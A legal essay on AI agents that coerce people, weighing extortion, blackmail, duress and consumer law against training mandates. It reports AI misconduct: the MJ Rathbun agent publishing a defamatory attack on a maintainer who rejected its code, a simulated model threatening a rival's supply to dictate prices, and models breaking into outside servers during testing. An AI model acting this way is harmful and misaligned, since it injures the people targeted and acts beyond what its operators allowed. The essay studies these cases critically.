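# Coercion by AI agents: punishing the conduct afterwards or requiring non-coercive dispositions in training

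## AI agents that threaten people, and two ways the law can respond

Coercion means getting someone to comply through a threat that the law or a moral standard treats as wrongful. People and firms now use AI agents for some of their buying, bargaining and correspondence, and an agent that can send messages without asking first can also send threats. Courts and regulators can respond after a threat is made by applying the rules on extortion, duress and unfair commercial practices that already bind people. Legislators can also act earlier by requiring developers to train AI models not to coerce.

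### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little step-by-step human direction. Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, an article about a free program for running agents, explains that an agent does what a chatbot would only tell its user to do, splitting the goal into steps and finding tools for each. An agent is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Surrounding software gives the model its instructions and any new messages, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results to it.

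Some agents also act when nobody has written to them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of six OpenClaw agents, describes two timers that make this possible. A "heartbeat" prompts the model, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist and deal with whatever needs attention. Scheduled tasks, such as a daily inbox check, start at set times.

Several parties influence what an agent does. The developer trains the model. The operator configures and runs an agent built on that model, and decides which accounts and tools it can use. The user gives the agent tasks, and is often also the operator. The agent acts for a principal, such as a retailer, and deals with a counterparty, such as the retailer's supplier, who may have had no say in how the agent was trained, configured or used.

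Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, including many quarrels and threats. Further training then rewards some kinds of response and discourages others. The resulting model has dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways across a range of situations. Researchers can express a disposition as a rate. For example, a model that sends threats in 4 of every 1,000 simulated negotiations has a weaker disposition to threaten than one that sends them in 90.

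Instructions then steer the trained model, usually in ordinary English. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The instructions began by telling Claude that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit from it. Shapira and colleagues trace an agent's behaviour both to the developer, who shapes it through training and system-level constraints, and to the operator, who shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings.

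A bargaining experiment suggests that both training and instructions affect how agents bargain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play buyer and seller in 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment. When models bargained against copies of themselves under a common set of instructions, the buyer took on average 40% of the gains from the deal with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Because the instructions were the same, the difference presumably came from training. Instructions also mattered. The prompts stated how heavily each side should weigh delay, and that setting accounted for 90% of the variation in a comparison that also covered model capability, buyer type and who made the first offer. These figures concern who gets the better price and don't measure how often a model threatens.

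### The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a software volunteer who had turned down its work. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) and three follow-up posts. The agent also kept a blog, which provides a record from its side.

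On 10 February the agent used GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, to propose replacing one function used in matplotlib's code with faster alternatives. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, its first attempt replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and failed the automated checks. The agent then narrowed the change to three places and measured a 36% speed-up.

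Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the task was meant for human contributors. Matplotlib's policy required a human who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code. Shambaugh had also written up the task for beginners to learn on, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, and Shambaugh says they would not have merged the code anyway.

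According to its own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent then searched Shambaugh's contributions, found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, wrote what it called a "takedown", and put it on a public website. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity, and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that it presented invented details as fact and used personal information gathered from the internet. The agent then left a link on the closed request with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder", which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. The lessons listed in the log include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The plans include watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and possibly appealing to the other maintainers.

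Whether this was a threat depends on how strictly one uses the word. A threat is a statement that the speaker will make the other side worse off unless it complies, and Shambaugh reports no such warning before the agent published its attack. But he describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's link to the post under the closed request fits that reading, since people who could reopen the request might see it there. The request stayed closed, and the agent posted an apology, although the attack stayed online. By Shambaugh's informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

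The operator came forward anonymously some days later. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find projects, submit fixes, blog about its work and schedule its own reminders, and after that mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator does not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's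 *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which is conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-text file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The software feeds this file to the model on every turn, and the agent can rewrite it. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", along with advice to push back against humans or AIs that tried to bully it. It had one rule, against being an "asshole" and leaking private matters, followed by "Everything else is fair game." It lacked the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", which appears in the default file in OpenClaw's documentation. Even so, Shambaugh found the file strikingly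 ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get a model past its safety training. If the file is genuine, its author encouraged the agent to be combative without telling it to harm anyone.

How much of this the agent did by itself is uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval. In that case, he thinks either the operator wrote a combative file and paid little attention, or the agent gradually made the file combative through its own edits. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered or knowingly allowed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

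The best evidence for autonomy is the timing. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack came eight hours in. The long posts also followed the research faster than a person could have written them. This is good evidence that software did the work, but weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point and the available logs cover only GitHub. Caution is also warranted because Shapira and colleagues found that their own OpenClaw agents rarely took the initiative and tended to ask for instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling may explain part of that, though, and Rathbun's operator claims to have given the kind of explicit orders to self-schedule that their agents mostly lacked. The 75% figure is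 an informed guess by the person the agent attacked.

It is also unclear how common such episodes are. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, lists this one as incident 1373. Nine months later, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, citing the Rathbun case.

### Four messages from a purchasing agent

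Commerce gives agents more routine occasions to make threats than disputes between programmers do. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. A simulation hints at what can go wrong. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of tests in which models run competing vending machines, mentions an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that made a rival dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate prices.

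Suppose, then, that a retailer's purchasing agent writes to a small supplier and demands a 15% price cut. The retailer has told the agent to get the lowest price it can and has not mentioned threats. The message goes on to state what the agent will do if the supplier refuses:

- (a) buy elsewhere;
- (b) withhold money that the retailer already owes the supplier;
- (c) report a real labelling breach by the supplier to the regulator;
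- (d) publish an embarrassing private email.

All four messages make the same demand in the same grammatical form, so a filter that looked for sentences of the form "unless you agree, we will" would catch them all. They differ in the baseline, the situation used to judge whether the supplier ends up worse off. With message (a), the supplier loses future orders that it may have hoped for but had no contractual right to, while with (b) it loses money that belongs to it.

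Message (c) is a more awkward case because a retailer may ordinarily report a real breach, and customers might well want it to. But the agent is offering to keep quiet in return for a discount, and if the supplier accepts, the faulty labels stay on the shelves. The email in (d) has nothing to do with the price of the goods and gives the agent leverage only because it embarrasses someone. Message (d) comes closest to what happened to Shambaugh, except that the purchasing agent announces the publication in advance and gives the supplier a way to avoid it.

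The amount of harm doesn't determine which messages are wrongful either. A small supplier that depends on one large customer might survive a late payment or a week of bad publicity, but go out of business if the customer leaves. That supplier could find (a) the most frightening of the four messages, even though it describes normal market behavior.

### The act or the design, before or after

It is easy to confuse what the law regulates with when it intervenes. A rule can address the act, here the message that the supplier receives, or the design of the agent that sent it, including the model's training and the operator's instructions. The law can intervene, meaning that a court or an official acts, before anyone has suffered harm or afterwards. A ban on extortion may well deter some people before any threat is made, but a prosecutor can bring a charge only once somebody has broken it.

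Because the two questions are independent, there are four combinations:

| What the law regulates | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| The act | A court orders the retailer not to publish the supplier's email | A prosecutor charges the person responsible for the threat, or a court undoes the price cut |
| The design | A regulator blocks the release of a model that threatens too often in tests | The supplier sues the developer for releasing a model prone to threats |

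Conduct law, which forbids coercive acts and is enforced after they occur, belongs at the top right. A disposition mandate, which requires a model to have or lack a stated disposition before anyone releases or uses it, belongs at the bottom left. The remaining combinations show that regulating design and acting early are separate choices, though they can look like the same thing because most of the argument is between conduct law and disposition mandates. A court order against publication comes early but concerns a single act. The supplier can ask for one only if it learns of the plan in time, as it would from message (d). Shambaugh had no warning and could not have asked for one. A lawsuit over the model's design comes as late as a prosecution, but the court would have to examine how the developer trained and tested the model.

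Shambaugh called for operator liability and for rules that would identify AI agents and make their owners traceable. Liability for the attack belongs at the top right of the table. The identification rules would help a court impose it, because a claim against an operator needs a name and Rathbun's operator has never given one. A regulator taking the bottom-left approach would not need the operator's name, but it would need to know which models to test, and Rathbun ran on several. It would also have to decide whether to test them as the developers supplied them or with an instruction file like Rathbun's, because the operator's instructions were also part of the agent's design.

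## What extortion, duress and unfair-practice law forbid

Courts have long dealt with people who send messages like the purchasing agent's four. Suppose for now that a human buyer at the retailer typed them, which sets aside the question of who acted, and with what intent, when software writes a threat. A prosecutor could charge the buyer with extortion or blackmail, and the supplier could ask a court to undo the price cut on grounds of duress. If the buyer had written to a shopper instead, consumer law might also apply.

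### Extortion, blackmail and coercion

US federal law has two main provisions. Section 875(d) of the criminal code, *Interstate communications*, forbids sending a threat across state lines or abroad with intent to extort money or anything else of value. It covers threats to injure someone's property or reputation, or to accuse someone of a crime. The maximum sentence is two years. The sender commits the crime by transmitting the threat with that intent, even if the supplier refuses the price cut and forwards the email to the police.

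The other provision is the Hobbs Act, section 1951 in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2023). It defines extortion as obtaining property from another person, with that person's consent, through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear. Consent separates extortion from robbery, because the extortion victim agrees to hand the property over, out of fear. The Act also covers attempts, provided they affect commerce, and the maximum sentence is twenty years.

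The word "wrongful" appears in the Hobbs Act but not in section 875(d). That difference mattered in the prosecution of Autumn Jackson, who said she was the daughter of the entertainer Bill Cosby. In January 1997 she asked Cosby's lawyer for $40 million and made clear that she would otherwise sell her story to the tabloids. The trial judge told the jury that it made no difference whether Cosby owed her money, because the law does not let anyone obtain money by threatening someone's reputation.

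In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected that instruction. It pointed out that people often make such threats without doing anything wrong. The buyer of a defective product may threaten to complain to a consumer agency or a television programme unless the manufacturer honours its warranty, and a club may threaten to post a list of members who have not paid their dues. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise such threats, and they read a requirement of wrongfulness into the section.

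Under their test, a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the sender has no claim of right (roughly, a legal entitlement) to what she demands and cannot reasonably believe that she has one. It is also wrongful if it has no "nexus", or connection, to a plausible claim. A club that is owed dues could therefore commit extortion by threatening to reveal a member's affair.

The court gave practical reasons for drawing the line there. If the club posts an accurate list, the members will probably pay and the matter will end. A blackmailer who publishes the secret normally gets nothing from her target, so her only leverage is the threat, and if the target pays, she can demand more.

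As the law firm Mintz (2019) recounts, the Second Circuit reheard Jackson's case and reversed itself five months later, because no rational jury could have found that she had a plausible claim to $40 million. But the court kept the test and later used it against a lawyer in *United States v. Avenatti* (2023).

Michael Avenatti represented a youth basketball coach who said that Nike employees had directed him to make hidden payments to players' families. Avenatti demanded $1.5 million for the coach. He also demanded that Nike hire him and another lawyer to investigate the company, for fees that reached $15 million to $25 million, and threatened a press conference if it refused. The coach may well have had a claim against Nike, but Avenatti had no claim of his own that the threat could relate to, and the court upheld his convictions under both statutes. The case is relevant to message (c) because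 Avenatti, like the buyer, offered to keep quiet about possible wrongdoing that other people had good reason to want to know about.

The Hobbs Act also requires property, and the U.S. Supreme Court read that requirement strictly in *Sekhar v. United States* (2013). The general counsel of New York's state comptroller had recommended against investing public pension money in a fund. He then received anonymous emails threatening to reveal an alleged affair unless he changed his recommendation. Investigators traced some of the emails to Giridhar Sekhar, a managing partner at the firm that ran the fund. A jury convicted Sekhar of trying to extort the recommendation itself.

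The justices reversed the conviction because property, for this purpose, must be transferable from one person to another. Sekhar wanted the lawyer to make a recommendation, which Sekhar could not have taken for himself as he could cash. The court classed his conduct as coercion, which New York law had long treated as a separate crime. When Congress wrote the Hobbs Act, it copied New York's definition of extortion but left out the one for coercion. The court did not decide whether section 875(d) has the same limit, because both sides had conceded the point.

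The 15% price cut is much closer to property than a recommendation is, because it moves money from the supplier to the retailer. A defence lawyer could reply that the retailer would only be keeping money it already had, but that argument is weaker under section 875(d), which covers any "thing of value".

State law can cover the gap that *Sekhar* left. Section 135.60 of New York's penal law, in the New York State Senate's *Coercion in the third degree* (2021), makes it a misdemeanour to compel or induce people to do what they have a legal right not to do. The offender must make the victim fear one of ten listed consequences of refusing. These include an accusation of crime, the exposure of a secret, and any act that would not materially benefit the offender but is calculated to harm someone's business, career or reputation. No property has to change hands, but the victim has to give in. Otherwise,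 a prosecutor can charge at most an attempt.

That statute would cover message (d) if the supplier agreed to the discount, and message (c) if the labelling breach were a crime. It probably would not cover (a) or (b), because the retailer benefits materially from buying more cheaply elsewhere or from holding on to cash.

In England and Wales the main offence is blackmail, under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*. A person commits it by making an unwarranted demand with menaces, with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. "Menaces" means threats, and English courts have long applied the word to threats of lawful action. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to back it up. The maximum sentence is fourteen years.

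Section 21 covers demands for any kind of act, but section 34 limits "gain" and "loss" to money or other property. Someone who threatens a colleague to get an apology, without seeking money or property, does not commit blackmail. A forced discount meets the definition, because "gain" includes keeping what one has and "loss" includes not getting what one might get.

English and American courts could disagree about a buyer who sincerely thinks that threats like (c) are a normal part of the trade. *Jackson* required the belief to be reasonable. Section 21 protects a sincere belief that the threat was proper, even an unreasonable one, but the Court of Appeal held in *R v Harvey* (1981) that defendants cannot rely on such a belief if they know the threatened act is a crime. Juries may also doubt that a buyer thought it proper to threaten a supplier with a private email.

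### The paradox of blackmail

In message (c), reporting the breach and asking for a discount would each be lawful. But two lawful acts can become a crime when someone makes one conditional on the other, which legal scholars call the paradox of blackmail. They have not agreed on a solution, and their competing explanations would treat some of the four messages differently.

James Lindgren, an American law professor, gave one of the best-known explanations in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), arguing that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to someone else. The regulator and the customers have an interest in the faulty labels, but the buyer settles their complaint privately with the supplier and keeps the proceeds. If the retailer had demanded a refund on mislabelled stock it had already bought, it would have been pressing its own complaint. Lindgren's explanation fits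 the examples in *Jackson* well, because the consumer with the broken product and the club with unpaid dues are both pursuing their own disputes.

The account works less well for message (d). Suppose the private email shows only that the supplier's owner once wrote something foolish about his brother. It is hard to name a third party with any real stake in reading it, yet (d) is the clearest case of blackmail among the four. Lindgren can answer that the leverage belongs to whoever would have read the email, but then "belongs" means very little.

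Einer Elhauge, also a law professor, offers a rival explanation that covers contractual duress as well as blackmail. His test is whether a threat is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have carried out the threatened act if they had been unable to use it as a threat. Otherwise it is a warning, and the other side can only gain from hearing it and having the option to pay. Under this test (d) is an easy case of a contrived threat, because the buyer presumably had no wish to publish a stranger's email until it became useful in a negotiation.

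The two accounts differ over a buyer who had already decided to report the labels and then thought of offering silence for a discount. This is still blackmail on Lindgren's account, because the buyer is selling something that belongs to the customers. On Elhauge's account, it is an uncontrived warning that leaves the supplier better off. That seems too generous to the buyer, since the customers lose either way. Elhauge's test also requires a court to establish what the buyer would have done if no bargain had been possible, which even the buyer may not know.

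Judges have mostly looked at the demand instead of choosing a theory. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes a 1937 case in which Lord Atkin held that what a person has to justify "is not the threat, but the demand". For message (c), the buyer would have to explain why a retailer should get 15% off because the labels are wrong. A retailer that had lost sales over the labels might be able to justify at least some of the discount.

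### Undoing the price cut

Duress is a contract doctrine that allows a party who gave in to a threat to cancel the resulting agreement. It carries no criminal penalty and does not help a supplier who refused to sign. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under its section 175, a party may cancel if the other side's improper threat brought about the agreement and left no reasonable alternative.

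Section 176 treats some threats as improper whatever the terms of the deal: threats of a crime, a civil wrong or a criminal prosecution, threats to sue in bad faith, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the recipient. Some other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair, for example when the threatened act would hurt the recipient without significantly benefiting the person who made the threat.

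The lack of a reasonable alternative is often the hardest thing to prove. The textbook chapter *Duress by Threat* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of a supplier who refuses to ship necessary goods unless the buyer pays more than the contract price. If the buyer could get identical goods from someone else, there is no duress. The test for whether the threat induced the agreement is subjective, so it doesn't matter whether the victim is unusually timid.

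With message (b), the obvious alternative is to sue for the unpaid money, but a lawsuit can take years and a supplier short of cash may not last that long. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska Pipeline* (1978), a shipping company close to bankruptcy had accepted $97,500 for bills of up to about $300,000. The company said its customer had deliberately withheld money it knew it owed, and Alaska's Supreme Court allowed the duress claim to go to trial.

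English law similarly requires illegitimate pressure that causes the other party to enter the contract. In cases of economic pressure, that party must also have had no reasonable alternative. A threat to break a contract can readily count as illegitimate, but a threat to do something lawful rarely will, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) shows.

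Times Travel was a travel agency that sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan, and only one airline flew the route. Several agencies claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement the following month. Its contract allowed both. Facing closure, Times Travel signed new terms that gave up its claim to the unpaid commission, and later asked the courts to undo them.

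All five judges agreed that lawful-act duress exists in English law and that Times Travel had not proved it. Nobody disputed that the agency signed because of the threats and had no reasonable alternative, but its case failed because the pressure was not illegitimate. Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, stressed that English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting and no doctrine of unequal bargaining power, so lawful-act duress will be rare in commercial negotiations.

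Lord Hodge identified two situations in which English courts had given a remedy for duress by a threat to do something lawful. In the older one, as the UK Supreme Court describes it, someone knows of a crime by the other party, or by that party's close relative, and threatens to report it to obtain a personal benefit. In an 1866 case, a son had forged his father's signature, and a bank pressed the father to take on the son's debts by implying that the son would otherwise be prosecuted.

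In the other situation, a party facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, then makes the claimant drop the claim. One shipowner promised a ship to charterers but hired it out to somebody else. It assured the charterers that it would find a replacement and compensate them in full. Once it was too late for them to look elsewhere, it offered the replacement only if they waived their claims.

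Lord Burrows reached the same result as the majority with a different test. He would have required a demand made in bad faith by a party that had deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability. Under his test, a party acts in bad faith if it does not genuinely believe that the money it claims is due, or that it has a defence to the claim the other side is giving up. Times Travel could not meet this test because the trial judge found that the airline genuinely believed it owed nothing.

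### Verdicts on the four messages

The table assumes that the buyer wants the 15% cut on future orders and has no legal right to it. For duress, it also assumes that the supplier agreed because of the threat and had no reasonable alternative.

| If the supplier refuses, the retailer will | US federal extortion | English blackmail | Duress, United States | Duress, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) buy elsewhere | No | No | No | No |
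| (b) withhold money it owes | Arguable, but an unlikely prosecution | Possible, depending on the buyer's beliefs | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| (c) report a real labelling breach | Likely | Likely, depending on the buyer's beliefs | Yes if it threatens prosecution, otherwise uncertain | Likely if the breach is a crime, otherwise uncertain |
| (d) publish a private email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |

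American courts treat threats like message (a) as hard bargaining, although a careless reading of *Jackson* would make it a crime. The court there repeated an older rule that a threat of economic loss becomes wrongful when someone uses it to get property to which he is not entitled. The retailer is not entitled to a discount, and losing a large customer is an economic loss. But in *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), for example, the federal appeals court for the western states held that threatening economic harm to get paid for a service is not extortion unless the victim has a prior right to be free of that harm. Message (b) is arguably extortion because the supplier has such a right to the money, whereas it has no such right to the orders in (a).

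Even so, a prosecutor is unlikely to take up (b). Customers often threaten to withhold payment in ordinary disputes, many times because they think the goods were faulty, and civil courts handle these disputes every day. If the buyer sincerely disputes the debt, the criminal case mostly disappears and the duress claim weakens.

The answer in (c) depends largely on what the buyer demands. If the retailer had to destroy mislabelled stock and demanded its cost, the demand would resemble the warranty claim in *Jackson*. A permanent discount has no such connection to the labels. The duress verdicts also depend on whether the breach is a crime or only a regulatory matter, since both the *Restatement* and Lord Hodge's older category refer to criminal conduct. Even if the breach is not a crime, the threat could meet the *Restatement*'s other test for duress if the discount is unfair and reporting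 the breach would not significantly benefit the retailer.

Message (d) fails every test in *Jackson*. The buyer has no claim to the discount, the email has nothing to do with the price, and publishing it would end the buyer's leverage. Duress in English law is a little less certain, but only because this kind of threatened disclosure falls outside Lord Hodge's two established situations. A court could still rely on the close link between duress and blackmail, or find that publishing the email would be an unlawful misuse of private information.

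### Consumer law and the gap between firms

Consumer law has a lower threshold than any of these rules. Article 8 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) treats a practice as aggressive if its harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and causes, or is likely to cause, a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Article 9 lists factors a court should consider, including timing, persistence, threatening or abusive language, exploitation of a misfortune the trader knows about, obstacles to exercising contractual rights, and threats of action the trader cannot legally take.

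Under this test an authority doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to coerce anyone or that any consumer gave in. A seller who threatened to withhold a refund already due unless the customer withdrew a complaint could be found in breach on the last factor alone.

The UK still bans the same three forms of pressure under its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose unfair-practice rules took effect in April 2025. Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's main consumer regulator, can now decide that a firm has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first taking it to court.

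US federal law has a more general test in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A threat is a fairly obvious way to make an injury hard to avoid, though coercion is not a separate category under the test.

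None of this helps the supplier much. The EU and UK rules protect people acting outside their trade, and the supplier is a business selling to another business. US law is a little more flexible because the Federal Trade Commission has treated small firms as consumers when they are the customers. In 2020 it sued a group of cash-advance companies, partly over alleged threats of violence against small businesses that owed them money. But the supplier is not the retailer's customer, and applying section 5 to its case would be new.

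The supplier therefore has to rely on duress and the criminal law, both of which are hard to use. A duress claim means suing a large customer, perhaps its largest, and proving that it had no alternative. A criminal case needs a prosecutor who is interested in a pricing dispute. A lot of pressure falls between (a), which is lawful, and (d), which is a crime. It would be an aggressive practice if a shop used it on a shopper, but there is no clear remedy for it between firms. Times Travel, for example, faced closure and still lost its case.

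Some sectors have special protection. An EU directive of 2019 forbids larger buyers of food and farm products from threatening commercial retaliation against smaller suppliers who exercise their legal or contractual rights. A small bakery that insisted on prompt payment from a supermarket could use that rule, but a maker of phone cases could not.

Unfair-practice law also does not cover consumers who coerce traders. If a shopper threatens to flood a small shop with false reviews unless it gives a refund, the shop would have to turn to the same general rules as the supplier, or to defamation law.

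### The Rathbun attack

The attack on Scott Shambaugh is harder to fit into these offences than any of the four messages, even assuming a person wrote it. The comment on the closed request was arguably a demand, since it reads naturally as a call to reconsider. But the author gave no warning before publishing the post and never offered to remove it if the code was accepted. Extortion, blackmail and coercion all involve making the victim fear something that has not yet happened, and by the time Shambaugh read the post, it was already public and the main harm was done.

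A prosecutor could argue that the post implied that more like it would follow if he kept refusing. The published log includes a plan to watch his reaction, which supports this argument a little but is a weak basis for a criminal charge.

The property requirement is a further obstacle. The author wanted a volunteer to accept a change to free software, which is very like wanting a lawyer to change a recommendation, and *Sekhar* puts that outside the Hobbs Act. If any property had changed hands, it would have been the code, and matplotlib would have received it. English blackmail fails for a similar reason, because the author was not seeking money or property and does not seem to have intended Shambaugh to lose any. Duress and consumer law do not apply either, because there was no contract and no trader dealing with a consumer.

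New York's coercion offence comes closest to covering Shambaugh's case, because it does not require a demand for property and it covers threats to publicise a claim, true or false, that would expose someone to hatred, contempt or ridicule. But Shambaugh did not give in, so the charge could only be attempted coercion, and the prosecutor would still have to identify a threat of future action.

Defamation fits better because it concerns what the author published about Shambaugh, who would not have to show that anyone demanded anything. His claim would rest mainly on the invented details he complains of, because defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation. The author probably wouldn't be liable for much of the rest, since insults about someone's character are likely to count as opinion in both countries.

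In the United States, Shambaugh would also have to show fault, which usually means at least carelessness about the truth. If a court treated him as a public figure in this dispute, he would have to show that the author knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. In England, he would have to show that the post caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. The readers who took the author's side would be useful evidence of that harm.

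Harassment law is a weaker fit because it usually requires repetition. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions, and the US federal cyberstalking statute also requires a pattern. One long post and a comment linking to it, published close together, would probably look like a single episode, unlike a campaign over several weeks.

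The coercion case would be much stronger if the author had written to Shambaugh beforehand, offering to hold the post back if he reopened the request. That would be a plain demand backed by a threat to his reputation, and in New York it could be attempted coercion. It still would not be extortion under the Hobbs Act or blackmail in England, because a decision about which code to accept is not property.

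## Who answers when software makes the threat

Suppose now that the retailer's purchasing agent finds the supplier owner's embarrassing email and, on its own, threatens to publish it unless the supplier cuts its prices by 15%. A prosecutor can't charge the agent and the supplier can't sue it, because an AI agent has no legal personality. A person or a company has to answer for the threat, and the coercion offences require somebody to have had a particular intent.

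How hard that is depends on what the retailer's manager did and knew. The manager may have told the agent to use the email. Or the manager may have given no such order, but left the agent running despite knowing it had threatened other suppliers. Or the manager may have only asked for the lowest price, with no reason to expect a threat.

### Ordering a threat and seeing one coming

If the manager ordered the threat, the agent is a tool, like a typewriter, and the manager is responsible even if the agent chose the words. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, concludes that AI does not change the analysis for a user who commits a crime with its help.

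Courts reached a similar result long ago for criminals who act through an "innocent agent", someone unaware of the crime. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction, even though the poison had reached the baby in a way she had not planned. Section 2(b) of the US federal criminal code similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had performed it themselves.

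A manager who only foresaw the threat is much harder to convict. Section 875(d) requires intent to extort, and knowing that something may happen is different from intending it. English judges allow a jury to find intent where a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, but an agent usually makes threats in only a fraction of its negotiations. If a model sends threats in 4 of every 1,000 negotiations, a threat to any one supplier is very unlikely. But if the retailer runs 2,000 separate negotiations, it should expect about eight threats, and the chance of none is about 1 in 3,000.

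A prosecutor could argue that the manager was therefore virtually certain the agent would threaten somebody. A court probably would not accept this as intent. Car makers are at least as certain that some of their cars will be in fatal crashes, and nobody treats them as murderers.

Prosecutors have sometimes avoided the problem by charging recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller* (2007), a case in which a woman kept walking two huge dogs without muzzles after about 30 incidents and repeated warnings. The dogs killed a neighbour, and the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering life could be enough for murder. Companies have been harder to convict. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over fuel-tank fires in its Pinto, and Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving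 test cars killed a pedestrian.

These cases would be of limited use against the retailer even if its manager had ignored 30 earlier threats, because recklessness is enough for some homicide offences but not for extortion under section 875(d) or English blackmail. The closest substitute is wilful blindness, where someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. A manager who suspected that the agent was threatening suppliers and switched off its message log to avoid finding out would be at real risk of conviction, unlike one who never thought to look at the log.

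The developer is even further from criminal liability. To convict a company of aiding someone else's crime, US prosecutors generally have to prove it meant to help. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Managers at Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached the advertisers, and juries convicted several of them. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after official warnings, but gave them the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. A developer that sells a general-purpose model looks more like FedEx, even if it knows some users will make threats with it. One that advertised its model as good at frightening suppliers would look more like Backpage.

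### When nobody intended the threat

If the manager neither ordered nor expected the threat, there may be nobody to punish under criminal law. This problem became a public issue in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during testing one of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

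The main US hacking statute applies to people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had meant to do this. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Raj also thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intent to its developer. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes.

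Other lawyers thought carelessness might be enough to hold a developer responsible. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson, a lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison suits a civil claim better than a charge of extortion, since the owner was careless but did not intend the harm.

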